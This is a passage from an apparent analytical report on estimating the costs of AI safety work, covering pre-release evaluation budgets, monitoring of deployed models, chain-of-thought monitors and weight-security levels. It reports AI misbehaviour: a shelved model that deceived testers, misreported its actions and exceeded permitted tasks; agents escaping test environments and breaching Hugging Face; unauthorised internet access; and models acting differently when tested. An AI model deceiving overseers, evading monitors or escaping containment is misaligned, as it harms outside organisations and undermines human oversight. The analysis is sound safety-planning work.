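Less is public about other developers' spending. OpenAI has filed confidentially for a share sale, so its prospectus isn't available. Google's parent company and Meta publish accounts, but these cover advertising and many other businesses, so even their research totals would reveal little about spending on AI safety. Anthropic said when it published its 6 percent figure that other developers could release comparable measurements. One developer's estimate for one week can't show whether 6 percent is high or low for the industry.

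None of the 37 indicators in the Future of Life Institute's index is named for safety spending or staffing. The closest are technical safety research and support for outside researchers. The institute also sent companies a survey with nine questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it. The institute's clearest finding on resources is that it saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

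The index's grades therefore don't show how much a company has budgeted for safety fixes. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, for what it does and discloses. A company could earn a good grade for describing a fault openly without setting aside money to repair it.

### How far the engineering comparison holds

An estimator can price the work left on a model even when its safety requirements are loosely specified. Loose specification is the most obvious difference between a model and a submarine or a waste plant, and a developer could cite such differences to argue that the cost of finishing a model can't be estimated. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and two honest engineers could disagree about what is sufficient. Suppose a filter that stops 95 percent of dangerous requests would cost $20 million and one that stops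 99 percent would cost $60 million. An estimator who doesn't know which the company wants can give both figures, and the company can settle on one by choosing a standard.

xAI's framework relies more heavily on quantitative benchmarks than most, according to METR, but the Future of Life Institute found no procedure connecting a breach of the framework's thresholds to the decision to release a model. An estimator could therefore tell when a model had breached a threshold, but not what work the company then had to do.

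Developers may also discover a dangerous ability only after training. Anthropic's draft prospectus said that unexpected abilities can emerge during training and may not become apparent until after release. Engineering programmes have this problem too, as the F-35's durability tests and the cracks in the shuttle's foam showed. The solution is to make the estimate conditional. If a new model has a 30 percent chance of crossing a threshold, and crossing it would raise the cost of safeguards from $10 million to $60 million, the expected cost before training is:

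Expected cost = (0.7 × 10) + (0.3 × 60) = $25 million

If tests then show that the model has crossed the threshold, the estimate should rise to $60 million. The forecast was reasonable when the estimators made it, but late discovery meant it was reliable only until the next round of tests.

Clean test results are weaker evidence of safety for an AI model than for most machines, because a model might behave differently when it is being tested. Anthropic told investors that models' potential awareness of its evaluations significantly limited its ability to assess their safety. A developer with few recorded deficiencies may therefore still need a large management reserve.

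Developers also replace models within months. Anthropic's draft described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as necessary to stay competitive. Suppose a fault would take six months to repair and the company plans to replace the model in four. Leaving the fault unrepaired is sensible if the new model doesn't have it and the company withdraws the old one. But because releases overlap, customers may keep using the old model, and the new one may have inherited the fault. The company could then put off the repair with each new model and never pay for it, much as the US Missile Defense Agency moved costs from one version of its systems to the next.

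An estimator can prevent this by listing each fault once, with all the models it affects, and keeping it on the list until none of them has it. Rapid replacement of models shortens the estimating horizon only for repairs specific to one model. Security and monitoring systems serve several generations of models, so an estimator can project their costs over years, as for a plant.

A more fundamental problem is that safety research has no natural end. A submarine programme finishes when the navy has its submarines, but new safety questions will keep arising as models become more capable. A cost to complete for safety research as a whole is therefore meaningless. A company can still set a yearly budget for safety research and estimate the cost of projects with a defined result, such as Anthropic's report on data retention.

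The hardest case is a release that depends on a discovery nobody has made. Suppose a framework required a reliable way of telling whether a model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested, and nobody had one. The developer could give its researchers $50 million a year to look for one, but they might not find it. The developer should list the requirement as unpriced in its estimate and state that it can't release the model until it meets the requirement. The US Department of Energy did something similar at Hanford when it openly left the waste plant's two problem buildings out of a new cost baseline.

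## Budgeting for evaluation before release

Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model's dangerous capabilities, behaviour and safeguards before release. It is easier to price than most safety work because a developer can count the tests, people and weeks it needs. The developer has to pay for model runs, data on how humans perform the same tasks, staff, outside evaluators and secure test environments, and allow time in the schedule. Developers publish few of these costs, so most published figures come from researchers who test what models can do.

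### Model runs

The cost of running the model is:

Run cost = tasks × attempts per task × model versions × cost per run

The research organisation Epoch AI published an unusually clear example in September 2026. Its benchmark gives each model one attempt at each of 68 unsolved mathematics problems, and each attempt ends after $300 of spending or 72 hours of work. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, at a cost of $218 and $247, and ran out of budget on the other 66. The formula gives a maximum of 68 × 1 × 1 × $300, or $20,400, and the run cost roughly $20,000.

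Epoch AI then made further attempts with larger budgets and different software around the model. GPT-6 Astra solved three more problems, and the computing bill for all the attempts came to over $220,000. The solutions to these problems cost between $363 and $1,384 each, so the $300 cap would have stopped them all. This is a test of mathematical ability, but a low cap on a test of dangerous abilities could likewise lead a developer to conclude that its model can't do something it could do for slightly more money.

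Testing can also miss an ability if the model gets too few attempts. If a model has a 5 percent chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt, a single attempt will probably fail. Ten independent attempts have a 40 percent chance of at least one success, and 30 have a 79 percent chance but cost three times as much as ten. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic made ten attempts at each challenge in Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, while Meta made up to 30. OpenAI made 16 attempts at each of its own exercises.

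Tests of reliability also need repeated runs. On one customer service benchmark, an agent (a model that uses tools and acts over many steps) succeeded 60 percent of the time on a single run, but only 25 percent of the time when it had to succeed on all eight runs (Hugging Face, *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, 2026).

Developers usually need to test more than one version of a model. OpenAI gave outside evaluators early versions of GPT-5 as well as candidates for the final release, according to the Future of Life Institute. Google DeepMind told the institute that it made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests. If a late change could affect the results, the developer has to pay to test another version.

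The cost per run is the hardest part of the formula to predict. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs of nine models for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, or less than $2 a run. By contrast, one pass of PaperBench, in which an agent tries to replicate 20 research papers, costs about $9,500, according to Hugging Face. The table shows what 12,000 runs would cost at these and other published prices.

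| Test | One run | Cost per run | 12,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | A coding, web, science or customer service task | $1.84 | $22,000 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Correcting a software fault | $0.08 to $32 | $960 to $384,000 |
| MLE-bench | A 24-hour machine learning competition | $73 | $0.9 million |
| FrontierMath Erdős | An unsolved mathematics problem | Up to $300 | Up to $3.6 million |
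| PaperBench | Replicating a research paper, including grading | $475 | $5.7 million |

These are all capability tests. The closest public figure for the cost of a dangerous capability is in the Future of Life Institute's index, which reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found and exploited software vulnerabilities, with the least expensive runs costing $50 or less. The average was presumably higher.

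Estimators have to check what "run" means in a published cost figure. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a cost of about $46,000 for 242 runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, or $190 per run. This is about 100 times Kapoor and Stroebl's figure because each run is one agent's pass through an entire benchmark. Multiplying the $190 by the number of tasks would overstate the cost by the same factor.

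Published prices can also be wrong. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) found that the costs reported on a leaderboard differed by up to 11.7 times from estimates based on the amount of text the models had processed. It also found that a sample of medium-difficulty tasks can understate the cost of the full test. A likely reason is that a model keeps working on a hard task until it reaches its limit, as GPT-6 Astra did on 66 problems. If half the tasks cost $20 a run and the harder half cost $60, the average is $40, but a trial using only the cheaper half would give an estimate of $20, half the budget needed. Developers should base the price on a random sample that includes the hardest tasks.

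One pass through SWE-bench Multimodal, a test of software repair, can cost over $2,200, so a developer that ran it 24 times while improving a model would spend more than $50,000. *EarlyEval* (2026) proposes reducing the cost of testing by predicting the outcome of an attempt and stopping it early. Hugging Face reports that testing agents only on tasks of middling difficulty cuts the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5 and keeps the models in much the same order. These methods make sense for ranking models but are riskier in a safety test, where one success on a very hard task may be the most important result.

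### Human comparison data and staff

A model's score on a dangerous task is hard to interpret without knowing how long a skilled person would take. METR measures this by paying professionals to do the same tasks as the models. It records their screens and voices to prevent cheating and pays bonuses for success and speed, according to its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

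METR's study used 286 successful attempts out of about 460, or 1.6 attempts for each usable one. The rest included failures, attempts that broke the rules and attempts at tasks the study didn't cover. A developer would avoid the last group but would still have to pay for failed attempts.

Long tasks are the most expensive to measure because they take the most professional time. When no attempt at a task succeeded, METR estimated the time instead. A developer could save money by relying on estimates, but an auditor might raise the same complaint as with the mixer in the invented chemical plant, whose price was based on one engineer's opinion.

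Some safety questions require a trial with human volunteers. In an uplift trial, researchers compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without a model's help. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic ran such trials for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for its successor, Opus 4.7, and that OpenAI had not mentioned a randomised trial since GPT-5. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, co-funded and coordinated a trial of whether several models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, could help novices with laboratory work relevant to biological weapons.

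Developers can split the cost of an uplift trial by sharing it, and reusing an old result costs almost nothing. But a result for an old model becomes weaker evidence about new models as they improve. If a developer's framework requires an uplift trial for each new model, the estimate should include a line for it. If the framework allows the developer to rely on an earlier trial, the estimate should list that reliance as an assumption.

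Staff write the tasks, build the software that lets the model act, and check the results, because automated scores aren't enough. Hugging Face reports that faults in the test environment affected roughly 40 percent of runs on two benchmarks, and that an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of the tasks in the original version of another. Kapoor and Stroebl used a language model to help inspect their records and found agents searching the internet for the benchmark instead of solving the task. A developer that budgets for running the tests but not for checking them could wrongly conclude from a faulty test that a model is safe, or that it is dangerous.

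### Outside evaluators

Developers pay for outside evaluation through fees, free use of the model and their own engineers' time. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it pays evaluators for their time and doesn't make payment conditional on their conclusions. OpenAI gives evaluators free credits to use its models, and reported no financial ties to METR or to the US and British government institutes that test them. Taxpayers presumably cover most of the institutes' costs. OpenAI's estimate can exclude those costs, but should include the credits and any staff time spent helping evaluators.

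Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for AI must give qualified outside evaluators adequate time, computing power and engineering support unless an exemption applies, as the Future of Life Institute noted in an earlier edition of its index. According to the same edition, the longest continuous period an outside evaluator had to test a model before release was two to three weeks for OpenAI's GPT-5, three to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more than five weeks for xAI's Grok 4. In the 2026 survey, only two companies gave a figure, and both said more than two weeks.

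Three weeks of access may be too short for slow tests. GPT-6 Astra took 15 and 16 hours to solve its two problems in Epoch AI's benchmark run. To finish 4,000 attempts of 16 hours each in three weeks, evaluators would have to run 127 at once. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both limit outside evaluators' usage, although they set higher limits for them than for ordinary customers. An estimator should therefore check that the planned attempts fit within both the access period and the usage limits.

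Longer engagements are becoming available. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz reported in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that one of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, and another, Transluce, will spend six weeks on its first assessment. Apollo's 24 person-months would cost $600,000 at an assumed rate of $25,000 per person per month.

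The tests also have to finish before the use they are meant to assess. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside evaluators finished testing its model after the company had started using it widely internally. That timing is acceptable if the tests are a condition of public release only. If they are also meant to show that internal use is safe, they finished too late, like the chemical plant's leak detectors, which were due two years after production started.

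### Secure test environments

A model that refuses a harmful request may still be capable of carrying it out, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta run some tests on versions that rarely refuse. These tests can be dangerous because the developer then depends more heavily on the test environment to prevent harm.

Several test environments failed in 2026, including one that let Anthropic's models into outside organisations' systems. Meta and Google also disclosed real-world breaches during misconfigured evaluations. Formulas based on tasks and attempts leave out the cost of harm to outside organisations, which someone other than the developer may have to pay. Containment is therefore part of the cost of an evaluation.

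Containment failures also stop other work. Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations during its investigation. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and monitoring. It later reported that a significant number of training and evaluation jobs remained paused until it could move them to more secure environments, though it prioritised safety work in the move. After another model got limited internet access on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

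For an evaluation team of 20 people who each cost $300,000 a year, an 11-day halt would waste up to $180,000 in staff costs. The delay to the release could cost much more.

A secure environment still needs work after engineers have built it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes isolated computers and network barriers, and says that teams of the company's strongest models continually try to escape from them. Those attempts require extra model runs, and somebody has to review the results and repair any weaknesses. An estimate that covers only buying the isolated computers will leave out this work.

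Cutting off the internet creates another cost, because some tests need information from it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a mathematics benchmark in which the model has an offline library of 476,000 research papers in place of network access. If a developer doesn't pay for such a replacement, a model may fail a dangerous task only because it couldn't look something up. The developer would then underestimate what the model could do after release.

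A secure environment can serve many models, so a developer may reasonably charge only part of its cost to each release, but the full cost has to appear in some budget. If the evaluation team expects the security team to pay, it should get the security team's agreement. Otherwise, the cost could be left out of both teams' budgets, as happened with hospital building work at the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

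### A worked example

Suppose a developer plans to test three versions of a new model on 400 tasks, with ten attempts at each task. Each attempt costs $40, including grading and isolated computers. The table uses invented but plausible figures for the other costs.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model runs | 400 tasks × 10 attempts × 3 versions × $40 | $0.48 million |
| Human comparison data | 640 attempts × 3 hours × $125 | $0.24 million |
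| Staff, including work on the test environment | 20 people × half a year × $300,000 | $3.00 million |
| Outside evaluators | 3 teams × $500,000 | $1.50 million |
| Total if the model passes | | $5.22 million |
| Allowance for a failed round | 50 percent × $1.16 million | $0.58 million |
| Expected total | | $5.80 million |

The developer needs one usable human result for each of the 400 tasks and expects to pay for an average of 1.6 attempts to get each one, which makes 640 attempts in total.

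Model runs account for only 9 percent of the $5.22 million, so a developer that budgeted only for computing would miss most of the cost. That share depends heavily on the type of task. If each run cost $475, as in PaperBench, the runs would cost $5.7 million and the total would double to $10.44 million.

The result is consistent with the one public estimate of the overall cost. In the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier suggested that thorough, timely evaluation of new AI capabilities might cost on the order of millions of dollars a year. He also pointed out that any given capability soon becomes cheaper to run. This may not reduce the evaluation budget, because the next model will probably need longer and harder tests.

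The $1.16 million for a failed round is $160,000 to run the tests on a fourth version, plus $1 million for staff and outside evaluators to investigate the failure and check the new version. If the developer also has to retrain the model, the estimate needs another line for the computing power.

The expected total of $5.80 million is an average over many releases. This release will cost $5.22 million if the model passes and $6.38 million if it fails once, so the developer needs access to the larger amount. The calculation assumes that the model passes its second evaluation. If every retest had a 50 percent chance of failure, the average allowance would double to $1.16 million.

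### The cost of failing a test

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model hadn't met its safety and alignment standards in internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. In some tests the model didn't accurately report what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off".

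OpenAI released a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that this was nearly two months after OpenAI had scrapped the earlier update so that it could establish stronger safeguards. OpenAI may have spent some of that time on ordinary development, since the new version was also better at professional work. Neither report gives the cost of the rework.

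OpenAI could have known in advance that a model might fail, though not that this one would. It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. For GPT-6 Astra, it also introduced an alignment evaluation that could block internal use. If a test can stop a release, there must be some chance that it will, so the budget should allow for more than one round of testing.

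There isn't enough evidence to say how likely a model is to fail. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra but shelved the version between them, and three models are too few to give a reliable failure rate. Past results could also be a poor guide because OpenAI has tightened its requirements since July. It now asks for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and for stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. Tighter requirements make a model more likely to fail, although developers may also get better at training models to meet them. The 50 percent in the example is therefore only an assumption, and a developer should replace it with the failure rate from its own tests.

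Delaying the release may cost more than everything in the table. If the new model would earn $1 million a week more than the old one, a seven-week delay would cost $7 million, compared with $5.8 million for the entire evaluation. The developer might recover some of this if customers wait, but might also lose customers to a competitor. Because the loss is forgone income, the estimate should show it separately from evaluation spending, along with the number of weeks.

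Managers who look only at the $1.16 million for a failed round will underestimate the pressure on testers. A developer can reduce that pressure by planning two release dates from the start, one for a model that passes first time and a later one that allows for a repair and a retest.

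## Budgeting for monitoring models in use

Monitoring is the automated and human review of what a model does while it is in use, inside or outside the company. Unlike a one-off repair, such as a new relief valve, monitoring is something the developer has to pay for every month until it withdraws the model. The cost also grows as people use the model more, so a developer that budgets a fixed sum will run short sooner if the model sells well.

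### The monthly bill

Monitoring has four main costs: computing for automated review, staff to review alerts, data storage, and the capacity to respond when an alert is real. The first two are the easiest to calculate.

Suppose a model processes 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a month at a serving cost of $2 per million tokens, or $20 million a month. The automated monitor adds 2 percent to that cost. Customers hold 50 million sessions a month, 0.1 percent of which raise an alert, and a reviewer paid $100 an hour spends six minutes on each alert.

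| Item | Calculation | Monthly cost | Monthly cost if the alert rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated review | 2 percent × $20 million | $0.4 million | $0.4 million |
| Human review | 50,000 alerts × 0.1 hours × $100 | $0.5 million | $1.0 million |
| Total | | $0.9 million | $1.4 million |

The total comes to $10.8 million a year. If use grows by 5 percent a month, the first year costs $14.3 million.

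Doubling the alert rate raises the yearly cost to $16.8 million, even if customers use the model no more. The rate could double because a new model behaves differently or engineers make the monitor more sensitive. The developer would need about 67 full-time reviewers instead of 33. If it didn't hire them, spending would stay at $0.9 million, but 50,000 alerts a month would go unread. An auditor should therefore check the backlog of alerts as well as the spending.

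The real alert rate could be much lower than 0.1 percent. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its employees' coding sessions over five months, and about 1,000, or between 0.001 and 0.01 percent, raised moderate alerts. None reached the highest severity, and many of the 1,000 came from staff deliberately testing the system. Customers may behave differently from employees, and a serious alert probably takes longer than six minutes to review, so a developer should measure the alert rate and review time on its own traffic.

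Storing a model's text costs far less than storing its internal activity. At about four bytes per token, the model in the example produces 40 terabytes of text a month, which would cost $800 a month to keep at an assumed $20 per terabyte. If engineers also kept 10,000 two-byte numbers from the model's internal activity for each token, one month's records would fill 200,000 terabytes and cost $4 million a month to keep. Having a monitor read those numbers as the model produces them and then discard them is much cheaper.

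A developer has to pay for staff to be available to respond to alerts, even when there are none. OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams at any hour for its most severe alerts. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five staff, allowing for leave. Three such posts would take 15 people, who would cost $4.5 million a year at $300,000 each. They can do other work between alerts, so the developer might charge only part of their cost to monitoring.

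A serious incident also needs an investigation. METR (2026) estimated that it used roughly $400,000 of computing credits to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI supplied the credits free, and METR took no payment, so the figure excludes staff time.

Some costs recur with each new model instead of growing with use. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trains separate activation classifiers for each model to look for warning signs in its internal activity. One part of OpenAI's automated search for weaknesses in Astra's safeguards took an estimated 200,000 hours of graphics processor time. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost $400,000, excluding the computing used by the attacking models.

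### Published overheads

Most of the published figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares three versions of a filter that checks what users ask and what the model answers, mainly to stop the model from helping with weapons. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (October 2025) covers a model that checks outputs against the company's safety policies. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) covers a monitor that looks for misbehaviour by the model itself during training and evaluation.

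| Safeguard | What it reads | Extra computing | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first classifiers | Requests and answers, separately | 23.7 percent | 0.38 percent more refusals of harmless requests |
| Anthropic's "exchange" classifier | Each answer together with the request | 50 percent | No figure given |
| Anthropic's two-stage system | Everything with a cheap probe, then suspicious exchanges with a stronger classifier | About 1 percent, if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic | 0.05 percent of harmless requests, over one month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic |
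| OpenAI's safety reasoning model | Outputs | Up to 16 percent of total computing in some launches | No figure given |
| OpenAI's misalignment monitor | Reasoning, tool use and the sequence of actions | Roughly 20 percent of the computing it monitors, varying by workload | No figure given |

These percentages have different denominators. OpenAI's 16 percent is a share of total computing. If that total includes the safety checks, the checks add 19 percent to the computing used for everything else.

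Anthropic's figures also need careful reading because their baselines differ. The peer-reviewed paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a 40-fold reduction in computing compared with the exchange classifier, which would cut the overhead from 50 percent to 1.25 percent. United Nations University presents the same 40-fold reduction as an improvement on the previous generation of classifiers, but a drop from 23.7 percent to about 1 percent is closer to 24-fold.

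Most of the saving comes from using the expensive classifier less often. The overhead of a two-stage system is:

Overhead = cost of first stage + (share of traffic escalated × cost of second stage)

The probe escalates about 5.5 percent of exchanges, according to United Nations University, and costs almost nothing to run. If the overall overhead is 1 percent, the second stage costs about 18 percent as much as serving each escalated exchange. If new customers made the probe escalate 11 percent of exchanges, the overhead would double to about 2 percent.

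An average false alarm rate can hide large differences between customers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) found that the first version of its classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of a set of general chemistry questions but 26 percent of a set of expert-level ones. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, so a developer can pay for more computing to turn away fewer chemists.

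The 2 percent in the worked example is reasonable for a filter like Anthropic's but much too low for a monitor like OpenAI's. At 20 percent, automated review would cost $4 million a month and the yearly total would be $54 million, five times the original figure. OpenAI's monitor needs more computing partly because it has to follow long sequences of reasoning and actions, while a filter checks whether an answer contains dangerous information. OpenAI runs both kinds of safeguard on Astra, and a developer that does the same needs a budget line for each.

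### OpenAI's plan to monitor all tool use

Before July 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, mainly internal use of its strongest models and their largest training runs. Diario TI reported that the Hugging Face incident began in cybersecurity evaluations where the monitors for misaligned behaviour weren't running. In August, OpenAI set a goal of monitoring the written reasoning, or chain of thought, in "all workloads where the model is connected to tools".

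OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the monitoring system the company had by late October, which has four layers, each more thorough and expensive than the last. Diario TI reported that the system covers every training run with reinforcement learning, every evaluation and every tool-using environment for models at least as capable as Astra. It also covers all internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but only most of the work done by somewhat weaker models.

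The lack of monitoring for the remaining work is a known deficiency, and fixing it has a recurring cost. Suppose a developer spends $100 million a month running models with tools and monitors 80 percent of that work. If monitoring adds 20 percent to the cost of the work it covers, covering the rest would cost another $4 million a month, or $48 million a year. An estimate based on the current monitoring bill would leave that out. OpenAI hasn't given a dollar figure for expanding its own monitoring, but its *Safety overview* (2026) says that monitoring customers' use of Astra with tools came at "significant compute cost".

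Some evidence suggests that spending on monitoring produces earlier warnings. When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident, its new system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. Diario TI noted that no independent check of this result had been published. Engineers who have studied an incident should also be able to build a monitor that detects it, so a live case from September is better evidence. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reported that the monitors flagged a model's unauthorised internet access within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

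### Paying for the monitor's replacement

OpenAI's monitor depends partly on models writing down their reasoning in a form another model can interpret. In September 2026 the company reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In ordinary tests this was mostly because Astra wrote shorter reasoning that often left out evidence the monitor needed. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote longer reasoning, and monitors that saw only its actions did better than they had with Sol.

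Models will probably keep getting harder to monitor through their reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how OpenAI's training methods and model designs affect two indirect measures of how easy a model is to monitor. They concluded that monitoring a model's reasoning will become harder as models become more intelligent, although they called both measures imperfect. Competition could speed this up. Astra uses a looped design, which lets a model repeat internal steps without writing them out. Outside experts told Fortune (2026) that they feared other companies would copy the technique and extend it until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

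A budget for the present monitor should therefore include its likely replacement, on a separate line. For Astra, the loss of visibility is a recorded fact. For later models it is a risk, so an estimator can weight the cost by its probability. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the developer in the example will need a new monitor after one year. Building it would cost $30 million, and running it would cost $1 million a month in computing instead of $0.4 million. Over two years, the expected extra cost is:

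Expected extra cost = 0.5 × (30 + 12 × 0.6) = $18.6 million

The current monitor and its reviewers would cost $21.6 million over the same two years, so including the replacement nearly doubles the budget. The developer would also have to run both systems together for a while to check that the new one works.

Parts of the replacement already exist, so a developer can estimate their cost without knowing what the full replacement will be. OpenAI's monitors also read models' actions and internal activity, and engineers can price an expansion of those methods. If the replacement needs a discovery that nobody has made, the developer can list it as unpriced.

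Another objection is that developers could keep models' reasoning readable instead, which OpenAI calls a core goal of its research. That might well be the better choice, but it isn't free if it means giving up a more efficient design. OpenAI has also said that it won't accept a further loss of monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. The estimate should show whether, at that limit, the company would pay for a new monitor, pay for that evidence, or hold the model back.

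### Universal or sampled monitoring

A developer can reduce the cost of monitoring by checking only a sample of sessions. A random 5 percent sample has a 99 percent chance of including at least one faulty session if the fault occurs in 100 sessions, but only a 5 percent chance if it occurs in one. Sampling can therefore easily miss rare problems, as it can when auditors sample deficiencies. Monitoring also can't interrupt a dangerous session outside the sample.

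The Hugging Face incident is stronger evidence against excluding whole categories of work from monitoring than it is for monitoring everything, although people often cite it for the latter. Many agents took part, so a random sample of all OpenAI's workloads would probably have included some of them. OpenAI had chosen what to monitor based on where it expected danger, and the incident began outside those areas.

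OpenAI now combines the two approaches. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reported that cheap probes screen most activity and that a random 5 percent of what they clear gets a fuller review. The most sensitive work goes straight to that review. Suppose a full review of every session would cost 20 percent of serving costs, and the probes flag 5 percent of sessions. Reviewing those and 5 percent of the rest would cost just under 2 percent of serving costs, or about $0.4 million a month in the example instead of $4 million. This seems the best arrangement for most customer traffic, as long as the developer pays for full review where a single failure could be catastrophic.

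Privacy is a stronger argument for sampling when people, rather than software, read the sessions. In the example, reviewers would read 50,000 customers' sessions a month. Some OpenAI customers have agreements that prevent the company from keeping their data, and OpenAI says its monitoring respects them, so it can't always explain in detail why it stopped a conversation. A reviewer without a record may need much longer than six minutes to decide, or may be unable to decide.

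Some services also limit what a monitor can do. On one of OpenAI's interfaces for software developers, certain requests carry no lasting identifier, so the monitor can raise an alert but can't link the requests or pause the conversation automatically. The company doesn't apply the misalignment monitor on an older interface, where Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time. "Universal" monitoring can therefore include several levels of protection, and an estimate should include the level budgeted for each service.

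Checking every action before it happens would prevent more harm but would slow every customer down. OpenAI's misalignment monitor runs alongside the model instead, and the company acknowledges that harmful actions can occur before it intervenes. OpenAI also expects the system to slow, pause or stop legitimate work occasionally. In ChatGPT and Codex, users may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the company's API stops. If the monitor in the example wrongly paused one session in 2,000, and each pause wasted ten minutes of a customer's time at $60 an hour, customers would lose time worth $250,000 a month, none of which would appear in the developer's monitoring budget unless they left.

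## Budgeting for security upgrades

Developers pay for security to keep outsiders from stealing a model and to keep the model from reaching systems it shouldn't. Monitoring costs rise gradually with use, but security costs rise in large steps. A developer may also have to commit the money years before it knows whether it will need the protection.

### The five security levels

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), from the US research organisation RAND, sets out the usual scale for protecting them. It has five levels, each corresponding to the strongest attackers that the defences could probably stop.

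| Level | Strongest attackers the defences could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
| SL4 | The most capable states, in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest security level, assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion. The $1 billion is what the attacker might spend, not an estimate of what the defence would cost.

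Estimators need to know which security level the developer has promised to reach. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Nevo complained that Google DeepMind planned only Security Level 2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI hadn't committed to any concrete security measures for comparable models. If a safety framework doesn't include a security level or equivalent standard, estimators can't tell how much security work remains.

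Protecting the weights may also not be enough. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes a separate five-level scale for the know-how behind a model, which exists in source code, documents and people's heads. A thief can learn some of it from a short conversation. A developer that has promised to protect its research methods therefore needs budget lines for protecting them, even if its weights are secure.

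### Paying before the need is certain

Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Their first draft focuses on work that developers must plan years ahead.

Much of that work is construction. The draft calls for a network with no outside connections, in rooms shielded to keep radio signals from escaping. These features are hard to buy gradually because one forgotten outside connection can expose the whole network. A developer therefore gets little of the benefit until it has paid for nearly all of the work.

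Hardware upgrades can take even longer. The chips that run AI models need to protect the weights even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer, and current commercial chips don't fully do this. Chip makers need years to develop such features, and a developer that doesn't ask for them while the maker is designing a chip can't change the design afterwards.

Staff also have to be in place early. Under the draft, only people with the highest level of vetting could enter the secure rooms unescorted, and two authorised people would have to be present at all times. If one round-the-clock post takes five staff, each site would need at least ten vetted people, at a cost of $3 million a year if they earn $300,000 each. Vetting includes interviews with each person and their referees, so a developer can't hire them in the week it finishes a model.

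The finished system could also make training more expensive, a cost that a construction budget wouldn't include. The draft limits how much data can leave the most secure area over the network, so larger transfers would have to be carried on encrypted disks or similar media. This might make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

When a security upgrade has a long lead time, multiplying its cost by the chance of needing it can give the wrong budget. Suppose a developer thinks it has a 40 percent chance of needing a higher security level in three years. Preparing now would cost $100 million. If it waits and then needs the upgrade, it will pay $150 million for rushed work and lose another $200 million while the model is idle.

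Expected cost of waiting = 0.4 × (150 + 200) = $140 million

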